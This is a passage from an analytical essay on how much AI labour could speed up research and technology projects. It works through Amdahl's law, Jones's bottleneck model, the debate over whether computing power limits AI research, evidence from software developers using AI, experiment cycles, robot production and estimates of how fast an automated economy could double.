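| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

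NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which its AI workers think 50 times as fast as people. Companies with more time have fewer chips, so that all three have the same total computing power and differ only in labour.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most about a tenth of its year. He argues that if losing that much labour makes a company ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least about ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster. People who think automation would barely help can avoid this conclusion by claiming that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, but few would want to claim that.

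The larger number of workers contributes little to this result. With Greenblatt and Lifland's exponent of 0.3, having 50 times as many researchers multiplies effective labour by only 3.2, whereas their speed multiplies it by 50. Together, these multiply it by 160, before any allowance for quality. Greenblatt's guess of a 20-fold speed-up is much lower, which makes sense if the unchanged supply of chips holds progress back. That guess equals the highest answer in Forethought's survey, where estimates of the speed-up from 30 fast copies of each employee ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

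### Whether gains and losses are symmetric

Greenblatt and Lifland themselves raise the most important objection, which is that AI companies may have balanced their spending on staff and chips so that losing labour hurts much more than gaining it helps. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual amount would hardly increase the harvest, because land would then be the limit.

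They reply that AI research has thrived on very different balances of labour and computing power. The computing power it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from about 12 years before they wrote. They also point out that companies can't simply pay for much faster or better people, so there is no reason to think that the present amount of labour is just enough. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could run the same thought experiment, and they would see NormalCorp as we see AutomatedCorp.

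One commenter answered that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that their number hasn't grown with computing power because the models have grown too. Greenblatt replied that researchers could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter doubted that experiments on models as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models. Another added that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Greenblatt accepted that this often happens, but noted that researchers still use some old inventions, such as the transformer, at every size.

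Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, which nobody today would know how to use. An industry that had always had so many chips and so few people would have developed other methods, such as automatic searches for good settings and training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp seems hopeless partly because it still uses NormalCorp's methods, and AutomatedCorp would have no matching advantage. This criticism of the number ten seems right to me, though SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp even with better methods.

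The one-week deadline causes a similar problem. A commenter kept thinking about training runs that wouldn't fit into a week, despite the essay's instruction to ignore this. Greenblatt suggested imagining that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster, and the commenter agreed in principle but couldn't get rid of the intuition. Readers who share it will overestimate how much the lack of labour hurts SlowCorp, and so how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

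Another commenter worried that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt agreed that the loss from such duplication could be severe. But he replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would make the work go about five times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's workers are already 50 times faster. This is a good argument for a large speed-up in work that consists of thinking, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory in which each test takes five weeks.

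### Choosing between the graph and the power law

One commenter suggested replacing these competing intuitions with simple models of task graphs, to see how many tasks can be done at once and how many must be done in sequence. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much to the evidence from the economics literature and from how AI companies divide research today. He may be right about AI research, which thousands of people already do. But nobody has staffed a nanofactory project with 4,000 people, so someone estimating its timeline has no such record and learns more from a task graph.

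Where a graph exists, the estimator should read W and C from it and use the scheduling limits. Applying λ to the whole project as well would count the waiting twice. Coordination still needs a separate allowance, because the graph leaves it out. In the example with 10,000 worker-years, if everyone spends a quarter of their time coordinating, the critical path grows from 5 years to 6.7, and hiring more people can't shorten it. Excusing the workers on the critical path from meetings would help more.

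The power law is useful for a task that nobody can break into parts, such as finding a way to image diamond. Suppose 100 researchers would need four years for this task, and the project instead has 10,000 AI workers of equal ability and speed. The task would take about two months if λ is 0.7, nearly eight months if it is 0.4, and a year if it is 0.3. The lower values seem safer for a hundredfold increase in staff, and an estimator could check them against crash programmes such as the Manhattan Project.

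The estimator should also set a minimum time, because the power law doesn't include one. If the researchers must run at least three six-week experiments, each depending on the one before, the task takes at least 18 weeks, so adding workers can't reduce it to two months.

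## What happens when AI speeds up only some of the tasks

Even if AI can do most of a project's tasks, it may leave some to people, or to machines it can't speed up. A nanotechnology team might have AI workers that design tools a hundred times faster than chemists, but still need people to prepare each surface and run the microscope. As the AI's tasks take less and less time, the remaining tasks come to take up nearly all of the project's time.

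### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a system speeds up when only part of it gets faster, and the law also applies to projects. Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, and AI does 90 of those weeks' work 100 times faster. The 90 weeks shrink to 0.9 and the other ten don't change, so the project takes 10.9 weeks, which is 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten weeks, so it can never go more than ten times faster.

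In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the project's time by a factor s, the sped-up part takes f/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − f. The progress multiplier is therefore:

progress multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of project time that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
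| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An AI that does 99% of the work ten times faster saves exactly as much time as one that does 90% of it a hundred times faster. Once an AI is fairly fast, learning to do additional tasks usually saves more time than getting faster at the ones it already does.

The law still allows a large speedup when AI helps with the task that takes up most of the time. If imaging diamond would take people ten years and everything else one year, an AI that helped only with the imaging could make the project up to 11 times faster.

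The shares in the formula are shares of calendar time on the critical path, not of working hours. If a laboratory's staff spend 90% of their hours programming while a slow experiment runs, faster programming saves no calendar time. Shortening one chain of tasks can also make another chain the longest, so the estimator should recalculate the critical path with the new durations.

Amdahl's law also assumes that nobody speeds up the slow tasks. In practice, a team that no longer needs to pay for design would probably spend the money on more microscopes and people to run them.

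### Jones's model of research with AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress possible. The machines include AI and equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges. The result depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest.

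The strength of these bottlenecks is a number called θ (theta). Jones treats the rate of progress as an average of the output from every task, and θ determines the kind of average:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a single task. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each starting with an output of 1, and the output of one then grows without limit. If θ is 1, progress is the ordinary average of the two outputs and also grows without limit. If θ is 0, progress is the geometric average, which still has no limit but grows more slowly. If θ is −1, progress is the harmonic average and can at most double. If θ is extremely negative, progress depends almost entirely on the task with the lower output, so it barely changes.

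Amdahl's law corresponds to a θ of −1, because a task with twice the output takes half the time and the times add up.

According to official statistics, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and machines and everything else account for the rest. Jones considers the case where machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. With θ at −1, research would then go only 2.25 times faster.

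Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5. When θ is −1 and the laboratory spends its money well, each task's share of the time equals its share of the budget. In a 12-month project, machine tasks, with a third of the budget, would therefore take four months and human tasks eight. Infinitely productive machines would cut the project to the eight months of human tasks, and 12 ÷ 8 is 1.5.

The machine tasks now cost almost nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the human ones. It can then pay for 1.5 times as much human work, which cuts the time for those tasks from eight months to five and a third. The project, which originally took 12 months, is therefore 2.25 times as fast.

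This last step is optimistic because it assumes that spending 50% more on people gets their tasks done 50% faster. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.4 for adding researchers, those tasks would go only 1.18 times as fast, and the whole project about 1.8 times as fast. If the human tasks are mostly waiting for experiments, the project's speedup stays close to 1.5 times.

Most of the benefit comes well before the machines are infinitely productive. Jones's formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 for machines ten times as productive as today's and 2.0 for machines a hundred times as productive, with a limit of 2.25. But much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that better AI doesn't improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

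Research speeds up far more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The next table shows how many times faster research would go when θ is −1 and machines initially do half of all tasks and account for a third of spending. The values 4 and 225 are Jones's examples, and the other entries follow from his formulas.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
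|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 225 | No limit |

The 225 is 15 multiplied by 15. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the tasks left to people originally took a fifteenth of the time, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 15. The other factor of 15 comes from spending the entire budget on those few tasks, and it applies only if fifteen times as much money would make them go fifteen times faster. That might be true of preparing samples, which many technicians can do side by side, but not of one long experiment.

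Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. With θ at −1, machines that are ten times as productive could do this by taking on 80% of the human tasks, and machines that are a hundred times as productive could do it by taking on about 60%. If AI takes on less than about half, it can't make progress ten times faster, however intelligent it is. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: if more than half of researchers' current tasks require someone to be in a laboratory, millions of geniuses on computers would not make research ten times faster.

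All of these figures hold the research budget constant, which might be wrong for a large AI workforce. In the model, progress is proportional to the budget, so ten times as much money would multiply every number in the table by ten. Jones also takes wages and equipment prices as given, because research is only about 3% of the economy. But a billion AI workers would do much more than research, and could make the whole economy rich enough to pay for many more laboratories. They could also push up the price of anything they all needed, such as electron microscopes, until manufacturers made more. An estimator should therefore state how much equipment the project has each year, as well as its budget.

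### The evidence about bottlenecks

The main evidence for a θ of −1 comes from research teams. *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) compared citations to a team's papers and patents with its members' individual citation records. The less-cited members predicted the team's result better than the more-cited ones, and the result was typically close to the harmonic average of the members' records. If one author's work usually gets 10 citations and the other's gets 90, the harmonic average is 18, while the ordinary average is 50. θ appeared to be below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied and about −1 in the median field.

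However, as Jones notes, that study varied the people, not the machines. A weak co-author can do damage to a paper that a brilliant colleague can't repair, but we can't infer from this whether a million AI chemists could manage with fewer sessions at the microscope. Citations also measure how influential a result was, not how quickly the team produced it.

Jones notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He also argues that AlphaFold made one part of drug design enormously faster without speeding up the whole process much.

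These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small task can't contribute much under either kind of average. If inverting matrices were 2% of economic research, making it a million times faster would speed up the research as a whole by 2% when θ is −1 and by 32% when θ is 0. Nobody can measure progress in economics well enough to tell these two cases apart, even though the overall speedup has no ceiling when θ is 0.

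The difference becomes large when AI labour is abundant. MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect assume that θ is 0. They raise the increase in cognitive labour to the power of labour's share of research spending, about 0.7, so a hundred times as much cognitive labour produces 25 times as much research effort before any allowance for duplication. With the same share and a θ of −1, unlimited cognitive labour would produce at most 3.3 times as much effort if the other inputs stayed the same.

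### Whether computing power limits AI research

People have debated this most thoroughly for AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Economists usually describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another and equals 1 ÷ (1 − θ). When the elasticity is below 1, θ is negative, and no amount of one input can make up for a fixed supply of the other.

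Epoch AI cites one estimate that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing at 0.7, or a θ of about −0.4. The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out what such values would mean for AI research if labour and computing power start out equally important.

| θ | Fastest possible AI research with the same computing power |
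|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times the present speed |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of θ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The post argues that a limit below ten is implausible, because unlimited AI researchers could make every piece of software more efficient and save on experiments in much the same ways that Kokotajlo and Lifland listed. It therefore estimates that θ is between −0.2 and 0. This argument infers θ from a belief about the limit, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks the limit is low.

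The case that abundant labour can get round a scarce input is stronger. If a factory doubles its workforce without adding machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but over the years the managers reorganise production to use them. This would explain why estimates of θ over long periods are closer to 0 than estimates over short ones. The post suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work within weeks. They would also make their algorithms more efficient, and an algorithm that needs half the computing power allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. And AI research has several possible routes to improvement, only one of which has to avoid the bottleneck.

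Since AlexNet, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers. One commenter argued that if the two inputs were poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers should have become crippling, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computing power as chips got cheaper. The commenter thinks neither has happened. Another replied that chips have become vastly cheaper relative to wages, so companies would use more of them per researcher even if substitution were difficult. Measuring substitution requires comparing the change in the mix of inputs with the change in their prices.

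The first commenter also imagined a world with today's chips and only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would do AI research only about four times faster than he does, but today's companies are obviously far faster than that. The post's author replied that Bob already has more chips than he can use, so labour and computing power would not be equally important in his world. That seems a good answer, but it means that the limits in the table depend on the starting balance of inputs and can't be applied directly to a project with a different balance.

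Sceptics have a better reply to the argument from history, which is that perhaps only large experiments matter. This point also came up in the debate about slow corporations. Suppose researchers learn little from any experiment smaller than 1% of the largest training run. A company with enough chips for ten of its largest runs a year could instead do at most 1,000 useful experiments a year. If its chips and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can still do only 1,000 a year.

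The post's author accepts that this weakens the historical argument, but guesses that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade. Algorithms kept improving anyway, so the author doubts that large experiments are essential. A commenter suggested that the number might not have fallen within individual companies, because they raised their spending on experiments as their models grew.

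*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at leading AI companies. In its main model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power need not stop AI research from accelerating. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so additional researchers achieve very little without more chips. The data on computing power and wages were limited, but the difference between the two results comes mainly from the choice of which experiments count, which the paper doesn't settle.

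The post's final estimate is a 10–40% chance that AI companies could, within a year and without new hardware, make software improvements worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power. The range is wide partly because nobody has measured θ for AI research with nearly as many AI researchers as the question assumes.

Later models differ in which uses of computing power they include. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on labour. In its model, better AI does more research per chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, a limitation noted in the paper.

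For other technologies, the scarce input is more likely to be laboratory equipment. An estimator with a task graph can avoid choosing a θ for the whole project by considering each experiment separately. For a molecular tool, choosing between 20 rounds of testing and five already involves an assumption about how far thinking can replace laboratory work. A chemist can criticise that assumption much more easily than a θ of −0.4.

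### What happened when programmers used AI

Software development offers some direct measurements. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

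| What they counted | Level after adopting AI, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the 180% includes commits by agents that work alone and can't publish releases. Excluding those commits, the increase was still about 140%.

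They used the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. This corresponds to a θ of −3, a much stronger bottleneck than Jones's −1. If we put their estimates into their formula, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9%. But they describe their model as highly stylised, and it underpredicted the improvement from agents that work alongside developers, probably because those agents help at several stages.

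Counting releases does not measure their value, and the study had little information about quality. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of newly launched apps had not increased in four app marketplaces, although most of the marketplaces had more new apps. The reason may be that the new apps are worse, which would be a failure of production, or only that users have not had time to find them.

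*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. Developers' monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so even this figure might partly reflect who chose to use it.

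The company's number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though the reversal rate wouldn't capture every kind of defect.

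This case supports both sides of the argument about bottlenecks. Human review became scarce when AI produced more code, as Jones's model would predict. But the company found a way round the shortage within months, as people who expect a θ near 0 would predict. It gave AI another task, so an estimator who held AI's share of the tasks constant would have missed this solution.

Neither study shows what full automation would do, because people still chose the projects, did some of the reviewing and decided what to release. If AI did those tasks as well, the human bottlenecks that the studies measured would disappear. In Jones's table, when machines are a hundred times as productive, automating all human tasks instead of 90% of them raises the speed-up from 59 to 225. Both studies also measured output per developer over a period, not how much sooner a particular product was finished. A developer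 who completes twice as many small changes may still take as long as before to finish a difficult one.

Software is also unusually easy to automate from start to finish, since an AI can write, test and release a program without any physical work. In a nanofactory project, even if all the computer work were automated, the surfaces would still have to be cleaned, the tools made and the microscope run. In a scenario with full automation, the estimator can set the time for human code review to zero, but has to keep those laboratory tasks in the graph and give each one its own duration.

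## Experiments, robots, construction and approvals

Laboratory and construction tasks take time for different reasons, and AI doesn't affect them all equally. For example, a technician has to prepare a sample, a pump has to empty a vacuum chamber, a supplier has to deliver an instrument, and a regulator may have to approve the work before any of it starts.

### Counting rounds of experiments

In a round of experiments, the team thinks about what to test, builds the sample or device, waits for nature (for a reaction to finish, say, or cells to grow) and reads the result. If each round depends on the result of the last, then:

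total time = number of rounds in sequence × (thinking + building + waiting + reading)

In the earlier example of a molecular tool, 20 six-week rounds took 120 weeks. Suppose each round takes one week for design, three for making the tool and preparing a surface, one for the microscope's chamber to pump down and cool, and one for measurement. Suppose also that each new tool has a 5% chance of working, so the team needs 20 rounds on average.

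| Change | Average rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| AI designs each tool instantly | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Equipment makes and measures tools twice as fast | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Better choice of tests halves the number of rounds | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| The team tests four tools at once | 5.4 | 6 | 32 |
| Simulation raises each tool's chance of working to 20% | 5 | 6 | 30 |
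| Instant design, faster equipment, four tools at once and simulation | 1.7 | 3 | 5 |

Thinking faster saves only a sixth of the time here, while needing fewer rounds can save three quarters. Testing four tools at once gives each round a 19% chance of success (1 − 0.95⁴) if the tools fail for unrelated reasons. This is almost as good as the simulation, but the team needs four microscopes.

Running more tests at once also helps less when each result determines what to try next. Suppose a process works at only one of 1,000 possible temperatures, and each test shows whether the temperature was too high or too low. A team running one test at a time can halve the range with each test, so it needs ten rounds. With nine tests at once, it can cut the range to a tenth each round and needs three rounds. Finishing in one round would take 999 tests. In general, k tests at once divide the range by k +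 1, so N possibilities take about log N ÷ log(k + 1) rounds. Nine times as much equipment makes this search about three times faster, and 999 times as much makes it only ten times faster.

Simulation saves a round of testing only if the team trusts its result enough to skip the test. Blue and colleagues could not skip it for their carbon tool.

An automated laboratory, in which computer-controlled robots prepare samples and run instruments, reduces the time needed to set up experiments and read their results, and can often run many samples at once. It doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for processes such as cell growth. If cells need two weeks to grow, the laboratory can complete only about 26 successive rounds a year, each using the results of the last, even if it tests 1,000 samples a day. An estimator should therefore consider how long each round takes as well as how many samples the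 laboratory can handle.

Automation is easiest when every round repeats the same motions. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji, owned by the robot maker FANUC, where robots have assembled other robots around the clock since 2001. Mixing 1,000 variants of one recipe in a laboratory is similarly repetitive. Finding out why a laboratory's pictures of diamond are blurry is harder to automate, because the team may have to rebuild the instrument between rounds.

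### People, instruments and robots

People are the actuators that an AI could use soonest, since directing them requires no new machines. In its research note on the industrial explosion, Forethought estimates that AI direction of manual workers could raise the world's physical output about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three factors:

- Workers would be about 2 times as productive, because AI would bring most of them closer to the best. Studies within firms find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
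- Organisations would be about 3 times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over the average firm.
- About 2 times as many people would do manual work, because AI would have taken over office jobs.

Multiplying the factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10 and calls uncertain. The first two factors may overlap, since better workers are probably part of the reason top firms are more productive.

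Even if the estimate is right for the economy, it is a poor speed factor for one project. Suppose AI already designs the molecular tools instantly, so each round takes five weeks, and AI direction makes the technicians twice as fast at building and measuring. The week of waiting stays the same, so a round now takes three weeks and the project goes 1.7 times faster. Doubling the number of technicians would help only if they could divide the work or had more microscopes.

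Existing instruments are also available immediately, but their number is fixed until manufacturers make more. If a laboratory uses its microscope for 40 hours a week, running it day and night gives 4.2 times as much microscope time. Many machines could do skilled work if they were better controlled. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Engineers had to program every motion of those arms in advance because the arms could not see or think.

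Robots could eventually replace the technicians, but manufacturers would have to build them first. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots companies made in 2025 and how many they could make by the end of 2030. The 2030 estimate assumes that demand rises enormously at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. The table shows annual production.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | More ambitious |
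|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

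The six-month doubling time for humanoid robots is weak evidence of future growth. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers today also want humanoids for research or marketing, since few of the robots can do useful work.

Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at earlier surges in demand. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. American synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still needed four years to grow from almost nothing. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

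They then examined the factories and parts a manufacturer would need. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China with no limit on spending, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one type each year and a humanoid needs six, so current output would supply only 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under strong demand.

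Their estimates assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots do not help to build robots, so abundant AI labour could speed up the expansion. For many projects, the number of robots available would hardly matter. A nanotechnology laboratory with 1,000 humanoids would need only about three weeks of production at the 2025 rate, although today's humanoids couldn't do the work. A project that needed a million capable humanoids would probably have to wait several years for factories to be built.

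### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Some technologies need far more machinery than a laboratory does. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart is an extreme example. For these, the estimator needs to know how quickly machines could make more machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, studies this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

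His calculation begins with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. An entry for cars, for example, gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. Binder used American tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors, and added data on how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out. He then imagined that labour was free and that the economy used all its output to expand. Every sector's output has to cover three uses:

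output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital needed for that output

Here g is the growth rate. Suppose there is only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 40 cents of goods and needs a dollar's worth of machinery, a tenth of which wears out every year. That leaves 50 cents for additional machinery, so g is 0.5 a year and the industry doubles in about 1.4 years (0.69 ÷ 0.5). With 398 sectors, Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest g, using a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann.

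Labour would not really be free, because somebody has to build the robots and computers. Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and works all 8,760 hours of the year. At $30 an hour, it does $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He also includes more expensive mining, a switch away from fossil fuels, and delays averaging one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The table converts his growth rates into years per doubling. "Emergency use" means factories run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance.

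| Costs included so far | Factories used as now | Emergency use | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, so it would double about once a year if it reinvested everything. In a later article, he claims that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not slow growth significantly. That seems too strong, because in his own calculation such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if factories are used as they are now.

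Limited metal supplies would reduce growth only slightly, because iron is plentiful and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem because, according to the appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the remaining oil could support building about one more economy the size of today's, but not five. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries instead would take about 1.5 years to double, before allowing for delays.

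None of these rates would apply at first, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery is about 1% of American output and would be 17% in the mix of goods that lets the economy grow fastest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift and estimates that energy output would probably take four to five years to double the first time, allowing for construction delays and some consumption. If half of all output is saved and delays average six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. A two-year technology project would therefore end before the economy had grown much.

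Forethought found a similar initial speed by simpler methods. Each year, American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital, so it could in principle double that capital in two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly because AI could run the factories at night and manage them better. It also imagines a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this estimate to one to two years because robots multiplying that fast would need new factories within weeks, then shortens it to about a year because AI would do the engineers' work cheaply.

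Forethought expects growth to accelerate from there, because industries usually find cheaper ways to make things as they produce more. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total would stay under six years however many doublings followed, so physical limits would soon stop the acceleration. Forethought's last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things faster than any ordinary factory could. However, the cost data behind this estimate come from industries that grew over years or decades while researchers improved the technology. Costs might fall less per doubling if production doubled every few weeks.

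### Why solar power might double in weeks

Binder also asked how much faster growth could be with better technology, beginning with energy. He used the payback time, which is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself. The growth rate of an economy that depends on that industry can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time. An electricity supply built from today's solar panels has a payback time of about 1.6 years, so an economy that runs on it could double no faster than about once every 13 months.

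Most of the material in a solar panel protects it outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a panel that lasts one year. It is a plastic film with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and robots roll it out on the ground and staple it down. A system of these panels, simple batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

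The factories that make the panels also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because each factory spreads that energy over decades of output. If the economy doubled every two weeks, the average factory would be only a few weeks old and would have made little so far. Binder represents this with a term that grows with the growth rate g, measured per day:

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

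The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to build factories and process materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across his four designs, it stays between about ten days and a month, even with 12 days of delay at every step of the supply chain.

The figure in weeks is much faster than the yearly figure because it is an upper limit on growth set by energy alone, for a system that nobody has built, while the yearly figure is for a whole economy that uses the methods of 2017. Binder found that even free energy would shorten the whole economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, if everything else used present methods. These two doubling times assume factories in emergency use and no buildings or equipment that exist only to serve human workers. He thinks robots and computer chips, which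 have long supply chains, could be harder to speed up than solar power.

The solar power system would also need development. Its best battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Known reserves of the caesium and iodine in the panels would run out after the world's power supply had doubled a few times, so engineers would need a different panel material or new sources of these elements.

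The assumed growth rate greatly affects how long a project must wait if it needs a lot of industrial output. A project that needs 64 times the world's current output of some product must wait for six doublings. That takes six years if output doubles every year, and about three months if it doubles every 16 days.

### Whether the fast growth is likely

Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He didn't explain why, but the assumptions support him. The yearly doubling requires that AI can do all the work in the industries that matter, that owners reinvest most of the output, and that governments let them build. Binder, commenting as djbinder, added that he assumes people have already done the research needed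 to create AI and robot workers. The model calculates a maximum speed under these conditions, but not how probable they are.

Trammell and Korinek agree that the conditions would have large effects, concluding that fully automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate" even without automated research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

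Binder answers both points. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers who had lost the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works if the remaining task is loading trucks, but most of those workers would need years of training to repair the machines that make computer chips. He accepts that regulation would slow the growth but expects some country to allow it, because the profits and the military advantage would be so large. This argument is about what would happen somewhere eventually, so it doesn't help to estimate how long a project in a particular country would wait for approval.

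Slow construction would reduce growth less than a ban on building automated factories. In Binder's model, the economy would still double in about a year and a half with factories in emergency use, even if money spent on buildings sat idle for two years on average. A ban would prevent this kind of growth entirely.

### Deliveries, construction and permission

For a single project, the estimator only needs to list the things the project must buy, build or get permission for, and give each one a duration. This doesn't require predicting how AI will be treated across the whole economy.

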